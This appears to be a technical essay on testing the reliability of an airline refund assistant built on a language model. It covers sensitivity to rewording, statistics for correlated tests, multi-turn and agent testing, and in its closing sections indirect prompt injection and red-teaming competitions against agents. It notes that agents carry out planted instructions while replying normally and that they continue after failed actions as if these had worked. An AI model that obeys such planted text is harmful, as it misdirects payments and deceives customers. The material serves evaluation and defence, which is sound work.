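Two versions of a request can get different results because of their formatting as well as their wording. Formatting includes capital letters, line breaks and whether a list of options has letters or numbers. The scoring method can also produce a difference even when the assistant behaves the same way. A test program that searches replies for "Refund approved" will fail "I've sent $312 back to your card", although the customer got her money.

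Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that changing only the formatting of a prompt could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites this result as one reason to distrust single benchmark scores. An airline can avoid much of the problem because its own software lays out the instructions and the booking record, so it can test one format and keep it, but it can't control how its customers word their messages.

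### How much of the variation is real

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on six sets of questions. They put each question into twelve templates, which are fixed text with instructions for answering.

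The traditional way to score a model on multiple-choice questions is to check which option it gives the highest probability. Scored this way on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the open model Gemma-2 had an accuracy between 25% and 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an automated judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't essential if the scoring is careful.

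This is good news for the refund assistant, because the airline can check the payment record to see what a customer received, however the assistant phrased its reply. But Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each set, under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template, which is a problem for an airline that wants to test only one wording of each request. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%.

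Their experiment also varied the template, which an airline controls and writes only once. Customers, however, reword the question itself. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models lost between 6 and 10 points of accuracy when the ARC questions were reworded.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions on a larger scale. They asked 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six open models from the Qwen 3 family, to answer factual and mathematical questions in their own words. The models always chose their most probable next word, so that random sampling wouldn't cause differences. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points. But on up to 23% of questions, the most common verdict on the answers to the paraphrases differed from the verdict on the answer to the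 original wording, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting verdicts. Human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases asked exactly the same thing as the original, so changes of meaning may explain a few of the conflicts but are unlikely to explain most of them.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took more care to check that rewording medical questions preserved their meaning. They had a model reword each of 200 exam-style questions in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three programs then checked whether each original implied its rewording and vice versa, and two language models and a clinician reviewed the rewordings that remained. This left 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings.

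Across 16 open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed the model's answer. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Recasting the question and switching to lay language had the largest effect, while abbreviations and passive verbs mattered less.

Alkaeed and colleagues took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. That criticism applies less here, because only the question changed while the template and options stayed the same. It matters more that the models had to choose a letter at once, without working through the case, and that they ran in a compressed form to save memory. Running Llama 3.1 8B at full precision cut the share of diagnosis questions on which it could switch between right and wrong from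 20% to 12%. Low instability isn't always a good sign, because a model that is wrong under every wording counts as perfectly stable. The model with the 15% figure answered only 29% of the diagnosis questions correctly.

A second clinical study, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), is weaker evidence. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions, and the rate of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. The method chose replacement words by numerical similarity, which can miss a change of meaning. For example, it replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

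The headline percentages in these studies are not directly comparable, because trying more paraphrases raises the chance that at least one changes the answer. In *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested a model that answers questions about chest X-rays, a single paraphrase changed the answer 4.8% of the time. At least one paraphrase changed the answer for 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% of questions with five.

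Hua and colleagues are right that poor scoring produced the largest swings in average accuracy, but their data and the later studies both show that individual answers still change when a request is reworded.

### What a stable average can hide

Suppose the airline tests 1,000 refund requests in two wordings. The assistant fails on ten requests in the first wording and on a different ten in the second. Rewording changed the result for 20 requests, but accuracy is 99% both times because the ten new failures offset the ten new successes.

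*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy.

Two assistants with the same average failure rate can affect customers differently. One might mishandle every wording of 1% of requests, and another a tenth of the wordings of 10% of requests, so that both fail in 1% of conversations. The first assistant's failures probably come from a few fare rules that the airline can find and correct. With the second, a customer it wrongly refuses has a 90% chance of success if she rewords her request. But a customer with no right to a refund can also try again. If one wording in ten gets him a refund, ten independent attempts give him a 65% chance, even if he learns nothing about which phrases work.

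### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the refund assistant. It covered 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Each task came in five paraphrases. The agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models, and the newest models were generally only modestly better.

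Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks, after excluding 24 that contained errors. Their score divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, so an agent would appear perfectly robust if rewording made it fail three tasks and succeed at three others. The score could therefore understate how often rewording changes the result.

Evidence on still newer models comes from tasks unlike refunds. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of alien creatures that models imagine. When the prompt was reworded, for example by changing "imagine" to "picture" or "creature" to "organism", Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Each average covers only ten replies, and an open-ended creative task gives a model far more freedom than a fare rule does.

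By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which also reports averages, found no statistically reliable shift across 262 reworded dilemmas in whether four models chose to help a living being or save an object first.

Newer models don't always give more consistent results. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) compared the websites that models cited for 30 pairs of equivalent search questions. The cited sites differed in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o and 83% for GPT-5.4. A search can return different pages even for an identical question, so rewording may not explain all of these differences. The results still suggest that an airline should measure sensitivity to wording on its own task and not assume that the next model will be less sensitive.

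### Why equivalent messages can get different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an explanation based on how a model represents text. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and transforms it layer by layer before predicting the next word. Let **h** be that state and Δ**h** the gap between the states for two equivalent prompts. For a small gap,

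change in the log-probability of the next word ≤ (size of the gradient) × (size of Δ**h**).

The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a change in the state. If the states of equivalent prompts moved closer together from layer to layer, the right-hand side would shrink towards zero and the model's predictions for them would have to be almost the same. Liu and Chu found that pictures of the same class moved closer together in this way through much of an image classifier. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 to about 70. The gradient fell in later layers, but the product of the gradient and the distance still rose.

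Answers can still match when the limit is high, and the formula is an approximation for small gaps, which a gap of 70 may not be. Liu and Chu therefore also removed the gap directly at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. They ran these experiments only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They also found that templates usually influenced the model's raw output scores more than the questions did, which is another reason for the airline to retest whenever it edits its instructions.

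*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models by breaking each answer's score into contributions from combinations of words. For instance, "green" and "hand" together can push a model towards the meaning "beginner". The researchers made trivial changes to the prompt template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Even when the final answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

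This instability shows that two matching answers can rest on quite different internal calculations. The customer sees only the answer, so the instability isn't itself a failure, but it weakens the case for expecting a third wording to match. Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, in models that use all their parameters for every word, and when the prompt included worked examples. The airline could add a few solved refund cases to its instructions and measure whether they help.

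### How many tests ten paraphrases are worth

Suppose the airline writes 300 cases, words each in ten ways and sees no failures in 3,000 runs. The 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate at no more than 0.1%, but the rule requires independent tests, and ten versions of one case tend to pass or fail together. The within-case correlation, ρ, measures how strongly their results are linked, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same).

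Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. For *n* runs in groups of *m* paraphrases,

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545 tests, and the ceiling rises to about 0.55%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model for the bound itself. Such a model gives each case its own chance of failure and assumes a particular spread of those chances. The two methods compare as follows for 300 cases, ten wordings each and no failures:

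| Within-case correlation | Effective tests | Ceiling from effective tests | Ceiling from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| 0.7 | 411 | 0.73% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The beta-binomial ceilings are lower in the middle rows because some faulty cases fail on only a few wordings, and ten attempts are likely to catch many of these cases. The last row needs no assumption about correlation, and it would hold even if the airline had run only one wording of each case.

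If a run has no failures, the airline can't tell which row applies, because the results don't vary and so can't be used to estimate ρ. It could estimate ρ in an earlier pilot, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to do this precisely. The human checks by Hua and colleagues offer a rough guide. They measured agreement between templates with Fleiss' kappa, which is nearly the same as ρ for right-or-wrong results, and got values between 0.67 and 0.79 on the six sets of questions. If refund requests behaved similarly, a ρ of 0.5 would be optimistic. But those questions produced many more failures than a good refund assistant would, and rare failures may cluster differently.

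Adding more paraphrases of the same case soon adds little. As the number of versions, *m*, grows, the effective number of tests per case approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their results. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand versions of one case count as at most two tests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item repeatedly, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

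Ordinary error bars don't fix this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared ways of calculating intervals for grouped questions, such as several about one passage of text. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model designed for groups contained the true value as often as they should.

### Dividing a budget between cases and paraphrases

If new cases cost nothing extra, the airline should use each case once. Let *B* be the variance between cases, *W* the variance between versions of one case, and *T* the total number of runs. With *m* versions of each case, the variance of the measured failure rate is

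(*mB* + *W*) / *T*,

which is smallest when *m* = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for repeated responses to one prompt, and the same algebra applies to paraphrases.

Messing reached a similar answer with real data from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated average, and the wording of the prompt for only 2.7%. The best plan was to use every available question before adding wordings. With larger budgets, this plan had roughly half the error of one that used a single wording. Sending each prompt three times left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as Messing's plan.

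New cases do cost something, though. Someone at the airline has to create a booking and work out the correct refund. Suppose this costs $5 per case, and each wording costs another 50 cents to write, check and run. The check matters, since "my flight was cancelled" can easily become "I cancelled my flight", and Alkaeed and colleagues had to discard about one machine-written rewording in eight. A budget of $3,000 then buys, at a correlation of 0.5:

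| Wordings per case | Cases | Runs | Effective tests | Ceiling with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 545 | 545 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 461 | 1,383 | 692 | 0.43% |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 545 | 0.55% |

Testing ten wordings of each case here gives no more evidence than testing one, even though it takes more than five times as many runs. The best number of wordings per case is roughly the square root of (cost of a case / cost of a wording) × (1 − ρ)/ρ, which here is √10, or about three.

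A random sample of real messages avoids the trade-off, because each message is a new case in a customer's own words. Paraphrases are most useful for cases too rare to collect, such as a relative claiming a refund after a passenger's death. The clinical results suggest starting with paraphrases that recast the question or replace the airline's vocabulary with everyday words.

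## How conversation turns and agent steps multiply the cases

Rewording changes one message, but many refund requests take several messages. A customer may give the wrong booking code, correct it, change her reason for the refund and then ask for the money on a different card. The refund assistant rereads the whole conversation before each reply, so an early message can affect a later decision.

Suppose the customer has 20 distinct moves at each turn, such as giving a booking code, disputing a fare rule or attaching a document. A ten-turn conversation can go 20^10 ways, or about 10 trillion. Testing them all at ten cents each would cost $1 trillion, and the airline's real customers would take ten million years to have that many conversations. Even this count is too low, because it ignores differences in how customers word each move and in what the assistant's tools return.

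Testing the 20 moves separately would cost $2, but it would miss failures that build up over several turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes conversations in which every exchange passes a check on its own but the conversation as a whole breaks a rule. For example, the assistant might tell a stranger the date of a passenger's flight, then the destination, then the hotel where the airline put her up after a delay.

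### Covering pairs of moves

Combinatorial testing can cut the number of cases without leaving any move untested. In its simplest form, the tests include every pair of moves for any two turns, but not every full conversation. The first two turns alone have 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs of moves, and each test contains only one of them, so the airline needs at least 400 tests. The same tests can also cover the other turns, because each ten-turn conversation contains 45 pairs of turns.

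A simple method comes close to that minimum. The moves are numbered from 0 to 19, and each choice of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, from 0 to 22 gives one conversation. Turn *i* uses move *a* + *i* × *b*, with 23 subtracted as often as necessary to get below 23. The spare numbers 20 to 22 can stand for any move. Because 23 is prime, the numbers at any two turns determine *a* and *b*, so every pair of moves appears at those turns somewhere among the 23 × 23 = 529 conversations.

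| Combinations the tests must include | Minimum number of tests | Cost at ten cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Every two moves | 400 | $40 |
| Every three moves | 8,000 | $800 |
| Every four moves | 160,000 | $16,000 |
| All ten moves | 10 trillion | $1 trillion |

The saving depends on each failure needing only a few factors together. Suppose the assistant pays the wrong person only when the customer corrects the booking code at turn 2, mentions a second passenger at turn 5 and asks for a different card at turn 8. A set of 400 tests would include each pair of those moves but have only about a 5% chance of including all three together. Since a language model reads the entire conversation, there is no obvious reason for its failures to involve just two or three moves. As with other tests by category, the results also don't provide a failure rate.

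The method suits written rules better than conversations. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the benchmark SOPBench, builds tests by varying which conditions hold. To book a driving test, for instance, a user must be old enough, be eligible and choose a valid time, which gives up to eight cases. A program that enforces the same rules supplies the right outcome and checks that the agent verified each condition before acting. On 663 tasks, GPT-4o passed 69% and six other models passed between 31% and 49%. Those models are now old, and the reasoning model o1 already passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones it was given. If a refund depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, the airline can test all 1,024 combinations for about $100.

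Another problem with a list of conversation moves is that customers respond to what the assistant writes. If the assistant asks for a booking code and the next move on the list is a complaint about legroom, the test may no longer resemble a real conversation.

### Customers played by another model

The airline can sample whole conversations and count each as one test instead of listing them all, because the 3/*n* rule holds however many conversations are possible. But before launch, a second language model usually has to play the customer, and its behaviour affects the result.

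Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how much an agent's success rate depends on the model that plays the customer. They kept the same agent, GPT-5.5, and changed only the customer model, over 375 tasks in telecoms, airline service, retail and banking. Across seven simulated customers, the agent's success rate on the airline tasks ranged from 64% to 92%. There were only 50 airline tasks, each run once per simulator, but chance probably explains only part of the 14-task gap.

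Each simulated customer had private instructions, including one to reveal details only when the agent asked. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer broke at least one instruction, most often by volunteering information. One, for example, opened with its name and phone number. Volunteering information barely changed the success rate, but in successful conversations it saved the agent about one tool call on average, so the agent passed without gathering all the information itself. Simulated customers abandoned or changed their goal less often, but when they did, the agent's success rate fell by about 52 percentage points.

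Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive simulator, at 18 cents a conversation, followed all its instructions 78% of the time, while one that cost under 2 cents did so 85% of the time. At the lower price, simulating the customer's side of 300,000 conversations would cost about $5,000.

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike real customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, people from four countries played retail customers with GPT-4o as the agent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. It also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (51%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%).

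Because these errors go in both directions, the airline can't correct a simulated failure rate by multiplying it by a fixed factor. Using a stronger model may not help either, since Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The airline could pay a few hundred people to play the customer in the same cases and see where their results differ from the simulator's.

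### From single steps to whole runs

An alternative is to test the agent's steps separately and calculate the success rate of a whole run. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no step affects another, the chance that 50 steps all succeed is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

For 99.9% of runs of about 50 steps to succeed, each step could fail only about once in 50,000 tries. A simple refund takes perhaps six steps, so each step could fail once in 6,000 tries and still meet that target.

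In practice, the steps affect one another. As Richard and colleagues point out, each output in a chain of steps becomes the next input, so an agent that opens the wrong booking will probably calculate the wrong refund as well. Some runs are also harder than others. Suppose nine in ten 50-step runs never go wrong, while in the rest every step fails 10% of the time. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but about 90% of runs succeed, instead of the 61% expected if steps failed independently. If the airline knows that each of 50 steps fails 1% of the time but not how the failures cluster, it can conclude only that between 50% and 99% of runs will be free of errors.

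If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective failure rate per step falls to 0.1%, and about 95% of 50-step runs succeed. Some errors can't be repaired, though. The assistant can search again after mistyping a booking code, but it can't take back $312 it sent to a stranger's card.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated business tasks for *One Success Isn't Reliability*. In each, an agent has to ask a customer for missing details, follow company policy and leave the database in exactly the right state. The travel tasks need 8.8 actions on average, twice as many as the retail tasks. If all steps were independent and equally difficult, the success rate on travel would be the square of the rate on retail. That predicts 65% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 50%, and 58% for GPT-5.4, which scored 68%. The two sets of tasks differ in more than length, so the number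 of steps alone predicts success poorly.

On average across 14 models, the main visible problem in 80% of failed runs was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet precondition. The share was 96% for Opus 5 and 97% for GPT-6 Astra. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. Li and colleagues classified the failures by applying fixed rules to the run records, so the categories describe the failures but don't prove their causes.

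These results seem to conflict with those of Rabanser and colleagues, whose agents coped well when tools failed. The results may differ because an agent's own earlier mistake can cause a failed lookup or an unmet precondition, which repeating the request won't fix. The airline's tests should therefore include refused payments and missing bookings as well as system outages.

### One success and twenty

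An agent that completes a task once may fail when it tries again. τ-bench, the set of airline and retail tasks that Zhou and colleagues gave to real people, introduced a measure of this in 2024. Each task has a customer with a goal, a database and a set of policy rules. The measure, called pass^*k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recalls that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the original retail tasks, but only 25% of the time on all eight. The table compares this with results from Li and colleagues:

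| Agent | Attempts per task | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt | Success on every attempt if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 8 | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.001% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.0002% |

The last two columns differ so much because failures concentrate on certain tasks. Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks in all 20 attempts and failed about 64% of its attempts at the rest. Kimi-K3 failed only somewhat more often overall, but its failures were spread across 82% of the tasks. Opus 5's pattern would be easier for an airline to handle, because the airline could send the kinds of request the model often fails to staff.

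Clustering also means that repeating a task adds little evidence, much like paraphrasing a request. Opus 5's score averages 10,140 attempts, but its standard error is 1.9 percentage points, about what 610 independent attempts would give.

Frontier models have improved since 2024 on tasks like τ-bench's. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, GPT-5.5 succeeded on between 59% and 89% of retail tasks, depending on the simulated customer. Later versions of the benchmark corrected the airline and retail tasks, according to *SEATauBench* (2026), so some of the gain over GPT-4o may come from better tests. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, no agent scores above 59%, but that set includes the faulty tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out, some of which have wrong answer keys. The airline has to check its own answer key carefully too, because it can't demonstrate a failure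 rate below 0.1% if the key is wrong in 1% of cases.

The gap is larger on the harder business tasks, where Opus 5 failed a third of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra failed 42%, though both models now have successors. Handling a simple cancelled flight is easier than most of these tasks, so the refund assistant may well do much better. But with scores like these, an airline has no reason to assume a failure rate of 0.1% before it has tested its own system.

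### Details that arrive one at a time

Customers rarely put everything the assistant needs into their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model receives the same information gradually. They split each of 600 complete instructions into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one fragment per turn. For instance, an arithmetic problem about making snowballs became a question followed by separate messages about the hourly rate, the target and how many melt.

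In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction arrived in fragments over several messages than when it arrived in full at the start. GPT-4.1's success at writing correct tool requests, the task closest to refunds, fell from 95% to 63%. When all the fragments arrived in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction as fragments explains little of the drop.

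Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to separate ability from consistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then build on the wrong answer. Repeating all the details to GPT-4o at the end raised its score from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it had the full instruction from the start. The airline could try a similar repetition by having its software list the booking, the reason and the amount before each payment.

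Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and researchers disagree about the cause of the drop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model understands, rather than a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, wrote that even frontier models still had the gap in May 2026. But they also trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance in gradual conversations, so training can apparently close most of the gap, at least for small models. The airline can check whether its model has the gap by running the same refund cases twice, once with all the details in the first message and once with the details spread over several.

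### Certified bounds for conversations

Some researchers want a mathematical guarantee for a whole conversation, because bounds on a single reply don't account for an attacker who reads that reply and uses it to choose the next message. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a lower bound on the chance that a model stays safe for *k* turns against such an attacker.

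The naive bound uses *p*, the lowest chance, across all safe points in a conversation, that the next turn is also safe. The chance of staying safe for *k* turns is at least *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.95, the bound is 60% after ten turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. It falls quickly because it assumes every turn is as dangerous as the worst one.

To improve on it, the researchers convert each conversation so far into a list of numbers and group similar conversations together. They then estimate two kinds of risk separately, for turns that stay within a group and for turns that move to another. In their worked example, a turn within a group is safe at least 98% of the time, and a move between groups at least 70% of the time. For 20 turns with three moves, the bound is

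0.98^17 × 0.7^3 ≈ 24%,

which is twice the 12% that the naive method gives with *p* = 0.9.

The gains in their experiments were more modest. For GPT-4o, the bound rose from 44% to 55% over five turns and from 20% to 32% over ten. The model's actual safety rate exceeded the bound when simulated attackers gradually escalated their requests: it stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations and 62% of ten-turn ones. GPT-4o and the other five models tested were old by late 2026.

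The guarantee covers only attackers who change up to five characters of a given message, so it doesn't cover a customer who invents a new story. The groups come from 500 safe conversations and may not include the situations an attacker would create. The structural assumptions can't be dropped, because the paper proves that without them *p*^*k* is the best possible bound for some systems.

A bound of 55% over five turns is little use to an airline that wants 99.9% of refunds to go right. For ordinary customers, a random sample of complete conversations is better evidence because it measures the failure rate directly, without multiplying worst cases.

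### Inputs the agent fetches for itself

An agent also creates part of its own input by choosing what to look up. Two runs can start with the same message from a customer who mentions a cancelled flight and a missed connection. If the assistant searches the rulebook for "cancellation" in one run and "missed connection" in the other, it reads different rules and may reach different decisions. The person who wrote the test chose the message and the contents of the rulebook, but couldn't know which pages the assistant would read.

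Recorded conversations are of limited use for testing a new model. If the new model asks for a document that the old one never opened, the recording contains no result to return, and the customer's recorded answers may not fit the new model's questions. The test needs working copies of the booking system and the rulebook, and a customer who can respond. Li and colleagues reset all of these before every attempt and judge the final state of the database, so an agent can reach the right outcome in any way.

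If the rulebook has 200 pages and the assistant can read any five in any order, there are about 300 billion possible sequences. The airline can remove most of them by having ordinary software select the page that matches the fare code in the booking record. This would also reduce the assistant's exposure to instructions planted in documents. But if the assistant can search the open web, its inputs will include pages written after the tests ran.

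## What hostile users and planted instructions do to a measured failure rate

Some of the pages an assistant reads may have been written to make it fail, and some of its customers will also want it to fail. This invalidates the central step of the sampling argument. Messages that customers almost never send add almost nothing to Zhao's sum. But an attacker searches among those messages for one that makes the assistant fail, then sends it repeatedly, so its share of use rises because the assistant fails on it.

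Attackers also learn from each reply what to try next, and they can post a working message online for others to copy. Jones and colleagues assume that users don't adapt, so their forecasts from sampled queries don't account for this. Richard and colleagues explain that established test methods need the space of behaviour to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole, but attackers look for the part that the sample missed.

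### Honest and hostile traffic

The airline can separate the two kinds of traffic. If *h* is the share of conversations that are hostile,

overall failure rate = (1 − *h*) × (failure rate with honest customers) + *h* × (share of attacks that succeed).

Suppose 0.5% of the refund assistant's million conversations are hostile, which is 5,000 a year, and the assistant fails honest customers once in 2,000 conversations:

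| Share of attacks that succeed | Failures from attacks | Failures with honest customers | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 498 | 0.06% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 498 | 0.15% |
| 100%, after one working attack spreads to every attacker | 5,000 | 498 | 0.55% |

A random sample of 3,000 conversations under the top row's conditions would typically contain about two failures, which gives a ceiling of about 0.2% on the failure rate. The failure rate in the bottom row is more than twice that ceiling, although the software is the same and the airline calculated the ceiling correctly. If each successful attack were worth the full $500, the airline's yearly loss would rise from $50,000 to $2.5 million. The hostile share would probably rise too, because a profitable method attracts more people and one person with a script can open thousands of conversations.

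People can also attack driverless cars, for example by blocking one or defacing a road sign. But they have to be on the street, risk injury and arrest, and affect only the cars that pass. Waymo's road record already includes any hostile acts its cars encountered. An attack on a whole fleet's software would be closer to the airline's problem, and Waymo's release criteria cover cybersecurity separately from predicted collisions.

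### Attacks that arrive through honest users

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document, web page or tool result that an agent will read. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to agents combining a developer's trusted instructions and outside data into one input. The model has no reliable marker for which text to obey.

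The attacker doesn't need to be a user or know who the users are. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a report on the model's tests), Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every agent that summarises it.

An airline could therefore have only honest customers and still be attacked. Suppose the assistant consults a partner airline's web page in 2% of conversations, or 20,000 a year, and somebody plants an instruction on that page. If the instruction works one time in ten, it causes 2,000 failures a year. Tests with the original page would show none of them. The airline should count both hostile customers and the conversations in which the assistant reads text that an outsider could have written.

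These failures can also be hard to notice. The agent may carry out the planted instruction and then write the customer a normal reply, so nobody complains.

### What large competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest public exercises in "red teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to test its security. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks, which come from the user, and 27.1% for indirect attacks, which are planted in material the agent reads. These two rates must use a smaller denominator than the 3.4% figure, since their combined rate is 12.7%, but the gap between them suggests that planted material misled agents more easily than users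 did.

The security company Gray Swan, with several AI developers and the American and British government institutes for AI security, later ran a competition on indirect attacks that also had to stay hidden from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers beat every model at least once (CAISI, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*), and even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios.

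The 0.5% is an average over skilled and unskilled attempts, so it doesn't predict how often a proven attack will succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. At that rate, an attack used in all 5,000 of the airline's hostile conversations would cause about 2,500 failures. Attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. The 44 attacks re-tested after beating Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on another company's product and then use it on the airline's.

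### The result depends on the attacker

Testing a model against a list of known attacks can make it look much safer than it is. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tried fixed attacks roughly 50,000 times on each model, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the successful attacks in its study came from a second model, which rewrote its request each time the tested model refused and usually succeeded within one or two revisions.

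In CAISI's tests of a Claude model from 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

The same thing happened with much newer models. Gray Swan built an automated attacker for coding agents and gave it 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. Anthropic reports these success rates, all for models that reason before they answer:

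| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 resisted nearly every attempt by a weak attacker but failed nine times in ten against a stronger one. It also looked safer than Fable 5.1 in the first test and less safe in the second, so testing with a weak attacker can mislead even a buyer who only wants to know which of two models is safer.

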